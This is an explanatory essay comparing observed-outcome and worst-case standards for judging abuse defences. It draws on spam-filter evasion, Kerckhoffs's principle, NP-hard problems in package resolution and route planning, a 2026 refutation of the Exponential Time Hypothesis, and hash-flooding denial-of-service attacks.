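# Defences that work in practice but are weak in theory: observed results versus worst-case security analysis

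## Two ways to judge a defence

Online services defend themselves against abuse, which is any use of a service to harm it or its users, such as spam, fraud or fake accounts. Most of these defences have no mathematical guarantee. A spam filter, for example, learns from past mail which messages to stop, and someone who understood the filter well enough could write a message that it lets through. Many such defences have still worked well for years. Security researchers and the engineers who run the services disagree about how much weight to give these results.

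A dispute over one commercial spam filter shows both positions. Proofpoint, an email security company, put its filter's scores in a message header that readers do not normally see. Some customers' servers bounced mail sent to nonexistent addresses back to the sender with the scores still attached. Researchers collected these scores, trained a model to imitate the filter, and studied the copy to learn what earned a good score. According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, the emails they then wrote got past the live system. In March 2020 the method entered the standard public catalogue of software flaws as MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*.

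Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) did not deny that the method worked. It listed what an attacker would need: spam rules that don't change (Proofpoint updates them every five minutes), a customer whose servers send those bounces, and a customer who relies on this one engine, when the vast majority also run a newer one that rescores mail in real time for each recipient. The company rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10 ("Low"). The codes behind that rating indicate that working attack code existed, and the only harm they include is a small leak of information. The response doesn't give figures for how much spam the filter stops or how often anyone besides the researchers used the method.

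The researchers had shown that a capable person could beat the filter. Proofpoint argued that hardly anyone would under its customers' actual conditions. Both claims can be true. More testing of the same kind would not settle whether the filter is adequate, because the two sides disagree about whether adequacy depends on what an attacker could do or on what attackers are likely to do.

### The two standards

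The observed-outcome standard judges a defence by the harm that occurs while it is in use. For example, Google says in *Email that keeps your private information safe* that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and nearly 10 million spam emails a minute. That is about 14 billion a day, so the remaining 0.1% could be as many as 14 million messages a day. The percentage is Google's own, and a service can only count the abuse that it eventually recognises.

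A fair measure of a defence's results includes false positives, which are legitimate users, messages or payments wrongly treated as abuse, such as a job offer sent to the spam folder. A catch rate means little on its own, because a filter that blocked every message would catch all the spam. TechRepublic's *Gmail Spam Filter Breakdown Affects 1.8B Users* reports that RETVec, a text classifier that Google added to Gmail, increased spam detection by 38% and reduced false positives by 19.4%.

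The worst-case standard measures a defence by what the most capable attacker within a stated threat model could do to it. A threat model specifies who the attacker is, what they want, and what they know and can do. In his slides on *Threat Models*, Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, starts by asking what you are trying to protect and against whom. In the Proofpoint case, the attacker wants mail delivered, can send plenty and can read the bounces, but cannot see the filter's code. The same filter would look much stronger if the attacker could not read the bounces.

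Worst-case analysis normally assumes an adaptive attacker, who studies the defence and changes method to suit it, as a spammer does by rewriting a message until it passes the filter. The term can be used too loosely. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), Nicholas Carlini broke Sabre, a defence meant to protect machine-learning models against inputs altered to fool them. Sabre's designers replied that they had tested it against adaptive attacks, by which they meant running a fixed set of attacks and reporting the worst result. Carlini answered that an adaptive attack is one "adapted to the specific details of the defense", and that hundreds of papers already offer defences that resist fixed attacks.

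The strongest support a defence can have under this standard is a security proof, a mathematical argument that it holds against every attacker in the threat model, given stated assumptions. The classic example is the one-time pad, in which two people share a random key as long as the message, keep it secret and never reuse it. An eavesdropper can then learn nothing about the message from the encrypted text beyond its length, however much computing power they have. The proof assumes that the key stays secret, so it does not rule out a thief photographing it. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) points out that, in general, a formal claim may not hold for the real system, and a number of proofs in cryptography have missed attacks.

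### Why assume the best attacker

One argument for the worst-case standard is older than computers. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a cipher that an army could use. The one now called Kerckhoffs's principle is that the system must not depend on secrecy, and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Only the key has to stay secret, not the tables, code books or machines. Kerckhoffs reasoned that if many people carry the equipment, the enemy may capture it in any engagement, even if every clerk is loyal. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, shortened the principle to "The enemy knows the system" (quoted in Tel Aviv University's *Kerckhoffs' Principle*). Petitcolas, who put the 1883 article online, points out that designers may still keep a method private, as long as they treat it as public while they design.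 One of the fixes that Proofpoint offered was to stop attaching the score header. Kerckhoffs's principle implies judging the filter by how well it works once somebody already has the copy.

Kerckhoffs also answered an early form of the opposing view. Some authorities held that wartime orders matter for only three or four hours, so a cipher that takes that long to break is good enough. He replied that some messages stay valuable for longer, such as a besieged commander's report to the army coming to relieve him. Worse, an enemy who has broken one message can immediately read every later one in the same key. Changing keys often would help, but he doubted that an army could count on doing so through a long campaign.

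Kerckhoffs required only that a cipher be undecipherable in practice, "if not mathematically", and he thought mathematical certainty impossible once the enemy might know the method. The one-time pad later proved him wrong about that, though its long random keys break his rule that officers should be able to remember the key without notes. His principle covers what to assume about an attacker's knowledge, but not how much evidence of strength is enough.

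In a 2001 talk, *Security and Software Engineering*, Bellovin warned programmers, "Your adversary is creating improbabilities." One of his examples is the race condition, a fault that appears only when two operations finish in an unlucky order. That order might come up once in a million times in normal use, but an attacker can repeat the attempt until it does. A good record in normal use is therefore weak evidence of how the program will behave under attack.

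Some failures do not show up in observed results. Bellovin describes an encrypted version of telnet, a program for logging in to distant computers, in which one piece of code generated random keys and another required eight check bits in each key to be set correctly. Random bits satisfy all eight checks once in 256 tries. Otherwise, the encryption code silently replaced the key with zeros, so 255 sessions in 256 used a key that anyone could know, though the connection would have appeared to the user to be working.

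Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes mainly about risks from advanced AI, illustrates the same idea with numbers in a fictional dialogue, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). A program that reads one kilobyte has roughly 10^2400 possible inputs. If 10^100 of them make it misbehave, each random input has about a one in 10^2300 chance of doing so, and testing a billion a second would almost certainly not find one before the end of the universe. An attacker who understands the program can choose inputs deliberately and may find one far sooner.

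The dialogue is better known for its distinction between ordinary paranoia and security mindset. Ordinary paranoia means imagining attacks and blocking them. A programmer worried about theft of a password file hides the file, then encrypts it, then hides the encryption key elsewhere. Yudkowsky objects that these barriers tend to fail together, because someone who can read the disk directly can probably read every hiding place on it, so seven hidden keys are not much better than two. Security mindset means distrusting one's own assumptions, here the assumption that nobody will read the file. The better design stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled value that the computer can use to check a password but not to recover it, so a thief who reads the file still has no password to type in. Yudkowsky would also hide the file, but as a second line of defence.

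Defences against abuse can rarely remove an assumption this cleanly. A mail service has to accept messages from strangers and decide which to deliver, and no design removes the assumption that it can tell legitimate messages from abusive ones. Writing a new rule for each new trick is what Yudkowsky calls ordinary paranoia, but there may be little else to do to improve the filter itself. The service can still limit the damage a message does after it gets through.

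Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, notes that observation can show that a system is insecure but can never show that it is secure. Dusko Pavlovic made much the same point in *Towards a Science of Trust* (2015), where he wrote that a system that survives every test is "simply not proved insecure". A year without incidents is consistent with a strong defence, but also with a fatal flaw that nobody has tried to exploit yet.

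Herley's argument also raises a problem for worst-case analysis. If no observation can show that a system is secure, then none can refute the claim that some countermeasure is necessary. If a service drops the measure and suffers no harm, the measure's advocates can answer that the attack has not come yet. New information can then only add countermeasures, and each one burdens someone.

### Why count the harm

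James Mickens, then a researcher at Microsoft, thought security researchers had stopped asking whether the attacks they studied would happen. He made this serious complaint in a comic column, *This World of Ours* (2014), which compares the threat models in security papers to telenovela scripts, full of villains with fantastic and oddly limited powers. He offers a simpler model in which the attacker is either Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, or someone else. A good password and some care with junk mail will probably stop anyone except Mossad, which no defence will stop. On this view, an elaborate defence is unnecessary against most attackers and inadequate against Mossad, and building it takes time that could be spent helping people choose better passwords.

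Recent research on intrusion detection, the software that watches a network for break-ins, gives the complaint some support. Many papers assume an attacker who uses a detector's gradients, which measure how changes to an input would affect the verdict. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that real attackers cannot see inside deployed detectors and that outsiders are not meant to query them. It cites Apruzzese's finding that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade detection in a real intrusion. That is a fair reason to spend money elsewhere, but a weaker reason to feel safe. Outsiders were not meant to query Proofpoint's filter either, yet the researchers built a copy from what leaked out, and anyone with a good enough copy can use it to compute gradients.

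Two classes of attacker are also too few. A reader named Evan, commenting under Bruce Schneier's post *Mickens on Security* (2015), objected that the distinction between them would blur as crime became more profitable and intelligence staff sold their techniques. *Thinking Security* (Bellovin, 2014) sorts attackers by skill and by how much they care about a particular target. This covers skilled criminals who want anybody's money and will go elsewhere if a target is hard enough, as well as an unskilled neighbour with a grudge who will spend weeks on one family's wifi. Most spam and bulk fraud comes from people who do not care whom they hit, and the economics of mass attacks follow from that.

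Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Microsoft, made the economic case for judging defences by observed outcomes in *Computer Security in the Real World* (2004). He observes that houses and shops are easy to break into, and that people accept this because perfect defences cost too much. Locks deter casual intruders, and the threat of punishment provides most of the remaining protection. Practical security balances the cost of protection against the risk of loss, which Lampson defines as the cost of recovering from a loss times its probability. If recovering from a break-in costs $100,000 and one happens every fifty years, the risk is $2,000 a year, so a lock that costs $5,000 a year is not worth buying even if it never fails.

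The sum is reliable only if the probability used in it is accurate. Lampson concedes that no accurate data exist on what security failures cost, since most victims keep quiet. He also concedes that attackers push systems into states that ordinary use never reaches, and that a competent attacker could damage millions of machines at once, which no burglar can do. The average loss over ten years may therefore be low only because the one attack that would have caused most of the damage did not happen in that time. His argument also relies on police, who can do little about a spammer in another country.

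Bellovin, who supplied one of the best arguments for the worst-case standard, also accepts the economic one. He says that for a business, insecurity is "simply a cost, not a state of sin", and that leaving out an expensive safeguard can be perfectly reasonable, provided the business is very sure what it has to lose and who might attack it. Early American mobile phones show how that judgement can fail. An eavesdropper could intercept a phone's identifying numbers and program them into another phone. The designers knew this, but they overestimated the cost and skill required, and they expected that there would be few phones and that attackers would want only free calls. In fact, repair technicians cloned phones with off-the-shelf test equipment, phones became widespread, and criminals wanted clones to avoid wiretaps.

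### Three meanings of "theoretically weak"

People who call a defence weak in theory may mean that no proof of its security exists, that somebody has described an attack on paper, or that somebody has carried one out. Much of the argument between the two schools comes from confusing these three meanings.

Software normally has no security proof, and practically no filter or fraud detector in use has one. This does not imply that an attack exists, but it does mean that a clean history deserves caution, even for something tiny. Bellovin describes a five-line cryptographic protocol, published in 1978, in which people were still finding errors in 1996.

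A theoretical attack is more specific, because one can check what it requires. Those requirements can be too hard to meet for years and then suddenly become easy. In a buffer overflow, for example, a program writes input past the end of the memory set aside for it, which lets an attacker overwrite whatever lies beyond. Tony Hoare, a pioneer of programming languages, complained in 1980 that language designers had not learned to check for such errors. In a 2007 lecture, Bellovin dates the first very visible exploit to the Internet worm of November 1988, and says the threat became serious with a how-to article in November 1996. After that, ready-made kits let attackers use the technique without understanding it.

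When an attack has been carried out, it matters who did it and how often. Criminals cloned phones for their own purposes. The Proofpoint evasion worked against a live system, but the people known to have done it were researchers preparing a conference talk. It is unclear from the catalogue entry and the company's reply whether spammers ever copied them, though mail logs might show this.

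## Route planning: an NP-hard problem solved every day

One argument for trusting an unproven method is that route planning is NP-hard, yet navigation software works, so a weakness in theory need not disqualify a defence that works in practice. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows a method that solves all instances of such a problem quickly. Most computer scientists believe that none exists, but this belief, written P ≠ NP, is unproven. Programs that tackle these problems therefore often use heuristics, methods that usually give good answers but are not guaranteed to.

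### An argument about software packages

Programmers developed this argument in disputes over dependencies, the other packages that a program needs in order to run. Packages can need conflicting versions of the same dependency. Russ Cox's *Version SAT* (research!rsc, 2016) gives a small example. Package A needs B and C, but B works only with version 1 of D, and C works only with version 2. If the system allows only one version of D, nobody can build A. An installer choosing among thousands of packages may have to search a vast number of combinations to find one without conflicts.

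By 2010 Robert Dunne had proved that this problem is NP-complete (NP-hard, but with solutions that are quick to check) for OSGi, a system for assembling Java programs from modules. He showed how to turn any 3-SAT puzzle into a set of modules. A 3-SAT puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition looks like "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The blog post *OSGi resolution is NP-Complete. So what?* (2010) announced the proof. Its author, who had led work on the specification, thought the proof explained why programmers needed a fortnight of intense work to write a resolver (the part that chooses the modules) and much longer to fix it. Thomas Watson, who maintained a resolver, commented that it could be fast enough in almost all cases for a finite set of installed modules, but he expected other problems with huge online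 repositories.

Google Maps came up in the argument in December 2011, on the mailing list of Jigsaw, a project to add modules to Java itself. In *How to drain your laptop battery using Jigsaw*, Glick (2011) posted a program that generated random sets of modules. Jigsaw's resolver effectively hung at around nine variables. Glick said the test was built to stress the system, and one proposed remedy was to leave the resolver unchanged and document that "pathological cases" might never finish.

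Peter Kriens, a prominent figure in OSGi, replied that another resolver, Felix, handled large systems very quickly. If Google Maps could get from Montpellier to Stockholm in under a second, he could not see why a program should fail in the much smaller space of software. Tulach (2011), in *What is (Re:) NP-Completeness?*, answered that Glick could surely write a few modules that would keep Felix busy "until its computer turns into dust". Tulach also pointed out that a route between two points is easy to find, and that the NP-complete problem is visiting every town. Kriens then offered a better comparison in *What is (Re:) NP-Completeness?*, writing that choosing modules is like planning a trip that avoids any town incompatible with another town on the route.

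This revised problem is NP-hard even with a fixed start and finish, because each choice of town can rule out others much later in the trip. But Google Maps solves a different problem between Montpellier and Stockholm, so its speed is not evidence about this one. Experience with packages provided better support. A later message in *What is (Re:) NP-Completeness?* conceded that new releases rarely go back to an older version of a library, perhaps too rarely to defeat heuristic solvers. In *Resolver and inefficiencies*, Reinhold (2012) quotes an exchange in which the maintainer of Eclipse's installer reported that a general-purpose 3-SAT-style solver worked efficiently and scaled very well.

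The same dispute arose in 2016 on LWN, a Linux news site, about software packages instead of maps. One commenter, niner, wrote that "Theoretical limits are irrelevant when it does work well enough in practice." niner compared this to the programs that colour source code in an editor. They would have to solve a problem that no computer can solve to understand every possible program, so they handle the programs that people actually write. In *this is sad*, nye (2016) disagreed, starting with the proof of NP-completeness but soon turning to observed results. nye wrote that Debian's tools were already slow at times with tens of thousands of packages, and that one of them would offer a seemingly endless series of terrible solutions. nye thought Linux distributions would have to divide their packages into smaller groups with fewer links between them to handle a thousand times more.

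Creager (2018), in *NP-hard isn't the end of the world*, makes the general argument that NP-hardness describes the worst case, so programmers who are confident they will never meet a pathological input need not worry about it. Creager suggests asking how hard it would be for someone to construct such an input. That is a sensible test for packages, whose authors want them to install, but an attacker might be willing to make the effort.

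### Two points or many stops

Tulach was right about the easy case, finding the shortest path. Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist, published a fast method for this in 1959. It works outwards from the starting point. At each step it settles the distance to the nearest unsettled junction, then checks whether the roads leaving that junction offer a shorter way to any of its neighbours. Because no road has a negative length, a later detour can never shorten a settled distance, and the program needs to examine each road only once or twice. Boyd explains in *Optimal Routes* that a website can return a route in a fraction of a second without trying every option, and that this route is sure to be the shortest if the website's information is correct.

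The problem becomes hard when the planner must also choose the order of many stops, as for a delivery van. This is the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest tour that visits every stop and returns to the start. Starting from one of 20 stops, the van can visit the other 19 in 19! (19 × 18 × … × 1) orders. This counts each tour twice, once in each direction, so there are 19!/2, or about 6 × 10^16, different tours. A computer checking a billion tours a second would take almost two years to check them all. With 25 stops, it would take about ten million years.

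A problem can have a huge number of possible solutions and still be easy. There are astronomically many ways to cross a city, but Dijkstra's method finds the shortest without checking most of them. A method from 1962 shortens the search for the best tour by finding the best way to cover each subset of the stops and reusing the answers. This cuts the work for 20 stops to roughly 400 million steps, which take a computer a few seconds. But each extra stop slightly more than doubles the work, so 100 stops would need about 10^34 steps. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the best algorithms for the general problem still take roughly 2^n time for n stops.

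The first premise should therefore be that planning a delivery round is NP-hard. Companies also plan delivery rounds every day, so the argument still holds with this correction.

### How solvers find good tours

Most programs start with a rough tour and improve it. The simplest improvement removes two legs of the tour, reconnects the two pieces the other way round, and keeps the result if it is shorter. For example, such a swap can remove a place where the route crosses itself. Repeating this eventually produces a tour that no single swap can shorten, though a much shorter tour may exist. The Lin-Kernighan method tries a chain of swaps before deciding whether to keep them.

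To find out how much shorter the best tour might be than the planner's, a solver calculates a lower bound, a length that no tour can beat. It does this by relaxing the rules, for instance by letting a tour use half of a road, as long as the roads at each stop add up to two (one to arrive by and one to leave by). Every real tour obeys these looser rules, so the shortest solution under them can't be longer than the shortest real tour. The solver then looks for rules that every real tour obeys but its current solution breaks, such as the rule that at least two roads must connect any group of stops to the rest. Adding these raises the bound. When that stops helping, the solver picks a road and calculates one bound for tours that use it and another for tours that don't.

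If the best tour found is 101 km long and the lower bound is 100 km, that tour is at most 1% longer than the shortest possible one, even if the shortest one is unknown. If the tour's length equals the lower bound, the tour is optimal. Concorde, which University of Waterloo's *BBZ25234* (2003) describes as a solver based on linear programming, can prove tours optimal in this way.

Finding an excellent tour is often much easier than proving that it is the best. The University of Waterloo's *IDA8197* records the history of a chip-design problem with 8,197 points. In June 2002, ten runs of LKH, Keld Helsgaun's version of Lin-Kernighan, found a tour of length 22,339 in about ten hours. Another program found one of length 22,338 in February 2003. Concorde proved that 22,338 was optimal in April 2017, 14 years after that tour was found.

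Real maps make both tasks easier than the worst case. Good tours mostly connect near neighbours, so a program can ignore almost all of the possible legs. Going straight from one place to another is also never longer than going through a third, which lets theorists guarantee that a fast algorithm comes reasonably close to the best tour. The best-known such algorithm, from the 1970s, joins all the stops with the shortest network, adds the shortest set of legs that gives each stop an even number of connections, and turns the result into a tour. Its tours are at most 50% longer than the best.

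In 2020 Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan improved this guarantee from 1.5 times the shortest length to 1.5 minus 1/10^36, according to Bill Gasarch's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Klein wrote in The Conversation that the algorithm often came within a few percent of optimal in experiments. The guarantee is far weaker than the usual result, so it would be a poor guide for anyone choosing delivery software.

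### The records, and where solvers struggle

Between December 2024 and March 2025, a team at Roskilde University and the University of Waterloo found the shortest walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea, a round trip with an estimated walking time of 178 days. It was then the largest road-map problem solved with a proof of optimality. A chip-design problem with 85,900 points, which the University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* dates to 2005–06, is slightly larger.

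These proofs took a great deal of computing, though the amount needed has fallen. According to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, a tour of 49,687 British pubs took 250 years of processor time in 2018, spread over many machines. A tour of 57,912 Dutch monuments took 97 years in 2021, and one of 40,426 Japanese shops took 43 years in 2024. Problems nearer the size of a real delivery round can be solved almost instantly. The University of Waterloo's *More Tours of South Korea* reports that finding the best tour of 383 Korean mountains took 0.88 seconds on a desktop computer.

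For larger problems, solvers settle for tours that are very close to optimal. In the forum thread *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*, a commenter called gku quotes the Korean tour team's result that their tour of 1.33 billion stars is at most 0.38% longer than the shortest possible one. University of Waterloo's *ARA238025* describes a chip problem with 238,025 points that is still unsolved. LKH found a tour of length 579,075 in 2002, and the best tour in the page's log has length 578,761, an improvement of about 0.05%. That suggests the early tour was already good, but the log gives no lower bound, so we can't tell from it how close the tour was to optimal.

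NP-hard problems still cause trouble in practice, as Jeremy Kun, a former Google engineer, argues in Halfspace's *NP-hard does not mean easy* (2023). Kun had never heard of anyone who really cared about the travelling salesman problem at work, but packing and scheduling problems are everywhere. At Google, Kun's team hoped to plan its data centres with one huge model, but soon reached the limit of what the world's best solvers could handle in about 12 hours. The team had to split the model into smaller ones and could no longer guarantee that the combined plan was the best. Developers of package managers have also had to write their own solvers, with special rules for packages, because the general ones were too slow.

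Some of these solvers' success therefore comes from engineers choosing problems that the solvers can manage. A commenter on Computational Complexity also says that solvers for SAT, the general form of 3-SAT, often fail in practice, but that people tend not to publish the failures. Lecture notes from MIT say that SAT is often very quick to solve, but that some practical instances still take exponential time.

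### What changed in October 2026

Many results about hard problems rely on a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, called the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced it in 1999. They conjectured that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is a fixed positive number. If c were 0.1, for example, every ten extra variables would double the minimum number of steps.

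OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal AI model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. The result means that for any rate of exponential growth, however slow, some algorithm solves 3-SAT faster on large enough inputs, but it does not make 3-SAT easy. Cook's *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026) quotes a simplified version by Shiva Kintali that states this as a running time of about 2^(εn) for any fixed ε above zero. Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since posted an elementary 18-page proof, according to Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

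In OpenAI's algorithm, the exponent grows like n × log log n / √(log n), up to a constant factor. The fraction multiplying n shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly. If we use base-2 logarithms and ignore the constant, it is still a half when n is 2^256, which is not far short of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the settings in OpenAI's paper that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

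Working solvers use a different approach called conflict-driven clause learning. They guess values for some variables, and when a guess leads to a contradiction, they record a new condition that rules out the same mistake elsewhere. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat this approach in practice. The refutation also yields no new result for the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

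The change is therefore in what researchers believe about how hard these problems are. They had used ETH to argue that many other problems have no fast solution. Those arguments have lost their support, though Fortnow points out that their conclusions may still be true. This matters for the worst-case standard because a security proof may rest on a similar assumption about what is hard to compute. If that assumption fails, the proof no longer shows that the defence is secure, even if nobody can yet attack it.

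P versus NP remains open. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, a version of the question for calculations built from addition and multiplication. Aaronson says in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that researchers had considered it a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. But practitioners might learn little even from an answer to P versus NP. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or P ≠ NP could be true while solvers handle every problem people care about.

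### Where abuse is different

An attacker who supplies some of the input can make a problem hard on purpose, whereas nobody placed South Korea's bars to make the shortest tour hard to find. Glick's test shows that a resolver may cope with ordinary modules and still hang on a few variables chosen to stress it. Another commenter on Computational Complexity says it is easy to build small formulas that defeat SAT solvers. The programmers who write solvers don't care, because such formulas don't come up in industry. They would have to care if someone could profit by submitting them, as attackers have done with inputs that slow down hash tables, a common way of storing data.

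This objection defeats the analogy, but not necessarily the defence. A spam filter's record is better evidence about attack than a route planner's, because spammers spent years trying to get past the filter and nobody designed the maps to defeat the planner. People defending the filter would do better to cite that record, though it covers only the attackers who have tried so far.

A slightly long route also does very little harm. Klein writes in The Conversation that nobody minds much if a salesperson drives a few extra miles. A tour that is 2% too long takes about 2% more fuel and time. But a filter that misses 2% of bad messages might let through some advertisements, or the one message that persuades an accountant to pay a criminal. The analogy with routing is therefore stronger for bulk spam, where each miss does similarly little harm, than for targeted fraud. It is weak even for software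 packages, where one conflict can stop the whole program working.

Averages can also hide harm in fields close to route planning. Kun describes solvers that stop once their answer is provably close enough to the best overall cost. Their answers could include many poor small decisions, because each barely affected the total, and this continued until the team responsible for those decisions complained. Similarly, a fraud detector that performs very well on average may still wrongly reject most payments from one small group of customers.

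A route planner can measure how good its answer is. It can add up the length of the tour and compare the total with a lower bound on the shortest possible tour, which limits how far the answer can be from the best. If the solver fails to finish, the person waiting will notice. A mail service has no comparable bound on the spam it has missed. It can estimate the amount by having people check a random sample of delivered mail, but a well-written fraud may fool them too.

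### Why cryptography needs a different kind of hardness

Hardness is an obstacle in route planning but the source of protection in cryptography, so easy instances help a route planner and weaken a cipher. A cipher's designer wants a problem that is easy to set and hard for an attacker to solve. NP-hardness alone does not guarantee this, because it means only that no fast method solves every instance, and most instances may still be easy.

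A cipher built on puzzles of which only one in a thousand was hard would protect about one user in a thousand. Cryptographers need average-case hardness, meaning that an instance chosen at random, the way the cipher chooses its keys, is almost certain to be hard. *NP-hard problems aren't always hard* points out that a large proportion of randomly generated SAT problems are easy, and that the attacker's worst case is the one that most favours the defender.

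Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, whose 1976 paper introduced public-key cryptography, hoped that the theory of NP-completeness might provide a foundation for it if somebody extended the theory beyond the worst case. Their own system used a different problem, which nobody has shown to be NP-hard. Nobody has shown that factoring large numbers, another common basis for encryption, is NP-hard either. Cryptographers use these problems because almost all large, properly chosen instances seem to be hard, though nobody has proved it. In 1995 the complexity theorist Christos Papadimitriou wrote that NP-completeness was "largely irrelevant to public-key cryptography".

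Success with everyday NP-hard problems does not mean that encryption is about to fail. Impagliazzo used the name Heuristica for an imaginary world in which P ≠ NP but NP-complete problems are easy on average. Public-key cryptography could not exist there. On the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow argues that the real world only looks like Heuristica. People solve many of the NP problems that come up in practice, but that is not the same as solving them easily on average, and encryption still works. He suggests either rethinking Heuristica or adding a new world, perhaps called "Practica", but says he does not know how to define it. SAT researchers told him that the hard problems are the ones designed to be hard, but nobody has yet defined this mathematically.

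## Hash tables: when someone chooses the worst input

Hash tables are very fast on average but very slow in the worst case. Programmers relied on the average speed until researchers showed that an attacker could cause the worst case over a network by choosing the input.

### Keys and slots

A hash table stores each item under a key, such as a phone number under a person's name. A hash function turns each key into the number of a slot in the table. A toy hash function might add up the positions of a word's letters in the alphabet and keep the last digit, which gives ten slots. CAT is 3 + 1 + 20 = 24, so it goes in slot 4, and DOG is 26, so it goes in slot 6. To find CAT later, the program repeats the sum and goes straight to slot 4. Programs add slots as the table fills, so each slot normally holds only a few keys. A lookup therefore takes about the same time in a table of a million keys as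 in a table of a hundred. Programmers call this constant time.

ACT also belongs in slot 4. When keys share a slot, the program has to search them one by one, and before adding a key it usually checks all of them in case the key is already there. If every key goes in the same slot, the second key needs one comparison, the third needs two, and so on, which adds up to n(n − 1)/2, or about n²/2, for n keys. For 65,536 keys, that is about 2.1 billion comparisons. Scattered at random over 65,536 slots, the same keys would need only about 33,000.

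Keys practically never all land in the same slot by accident. If a table has 1,000 slots, the chance that ten random keys do so is 1 in 10^27. But anyone who knows the toy function can make it happen by choosing keys that are anagrams of each other.

### The attacks of 2003

In *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, Crosby and Wallach (2003) attacked real programs by choosing the worst input for their hash tables. A denial-of-service attack makes a service unusable for other people, usually by sending it more traffic than it can handle, but this attack needed very little traffic. The attacker had to know the hash function, choose the keys and get enough of them into the table.

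"Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks" (Crosby and Wallach, 2003) reports attacks on the built-in hash tables of two versions of the programming language Perl, which used different hash functions. About an hour of computing produced enough colliding keys to attack both. Loading some 90,000 of these keys took one version 6,506 seconds and the other 6,838, or almost two hours each. When each version was given the keys meant for the other, it finished in under two seconds. The keys were therefore slow to store only with the hash function they were chosen for.

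Crosby and Wallach's attack on Bro, a system that watches a network for break-ins, had more serious implications because it could let an intruder break in undetected. Bro needed 44.5 minutes of processor time for about 65,000 chosen packets, compared with 0.86 minutes for random ones. When they sent chosen packets at 16 kilobits a second, a fraction of what a dial-up modem could carry, Bro missed up to 71% of its incoming traffic. The test machine was slow, though, and Crosby and Wallach note that an ordinary flood of packets at 400 kilobits a second would also have overwhelmed it, so choosing the packets reduced the bandwidth needed by a factor of about 25.

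Other programs did better. Under attack, Squid, which stores copies of web pages, took 14.57 minutes instead of 10.55 to load about 143,000 addresses. Daniel Bernstein's program for storing internet address lookups was less vulnerable because it gave up on a search after 100 entries. Bernstein had added that limit in 1999, explaining in a code comment that it protected against "hash flooding". Solar Designer (2003), in *Algorimic Complexity Attacks*, pointed out that a 1998 article in the hacker magazine Phrack had already described the attack and how to avoid it.

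### Eight years of mostly ordinary keys

Perl's developers quickly changed the hash function so that, by the end of June 2003, it started from a random number, called a seed, each time a program ran, according to Perl's weekly development summary (Perl, 2003). This changed the order in which Perl listed a table's contents and exposed a few bugs in code that had accidentally relied on the old order.

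Python's developers were not persuaded. Hettinger (2003), in *Algoritmic Complexity Attack on Python*, asked whether the research had found any online application that let a stranger submit huge numbers of meaningless keys. In a message that Crosby (2003) quotes in the same thread, Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, estimated that 99.99% of Python programs were not vulnerable, because they did not take large amounts of data from untrusted sources. Python uses hash tables for almost everything, so a slower hash function would slow down everybody's programs "for the solution to a problem they don't have". Eby (2003) suggested that developers who thought their application was at risk could protect it themselves.

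Crosby replied with measurements showing that Python took 19 seconds to process 10,000 chosen keys, instead of 0.2 seconds, and 4 seconds to process 5,000. But he said he could only guess which Python applications this would affect, so he had no answer to Hettinger's question.

The main version of the Ruby language added a random seed in 2008. Most other languages did nothing, and Boßlet writes in *breaking murmur hash flooding dos reloaded* (2012) that nobody seems to have checked whether the attack worked on them. Then Alexander Klink and Julian Wälde came across a section on the subject in Perl's manual, as they recount in their slides for *Efficient Denial of Service Attacks on Web Application Platforms* (2011). In December 2011 they announced that PHP, Java, Microsoft's ASP.NET and Google's JavaScript engine V8 were fully vulnerable, and that some versions of Python and Ruby were too.

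An attacker needed only to submit a web form, because the server software puts the names of a form's fields into a hash table before the website's own code sees them. This answered Hettinger's question, since nearly every site built with these tools accepted keys from strangers. It also undermined Eby's suggestion, because a site's developer would have had to change the server software. Klink and Wälde's advisory, which adam (2011) quotes in full in *n.runs-SA-2011.004*, estimates that a single two-megabyte form could occupy a processor core for about 44 minutes on Tomcat, a Java web server, and for about six hours on Ruby. Many PHP servers stopped work on a request after 30 or 60 seconds, but an attacker could send another. One reader replied that the problem was practically limited to Java and some versions of Python and Ruby, because a PHP add-on called Suhosin had long since dealt with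 it.

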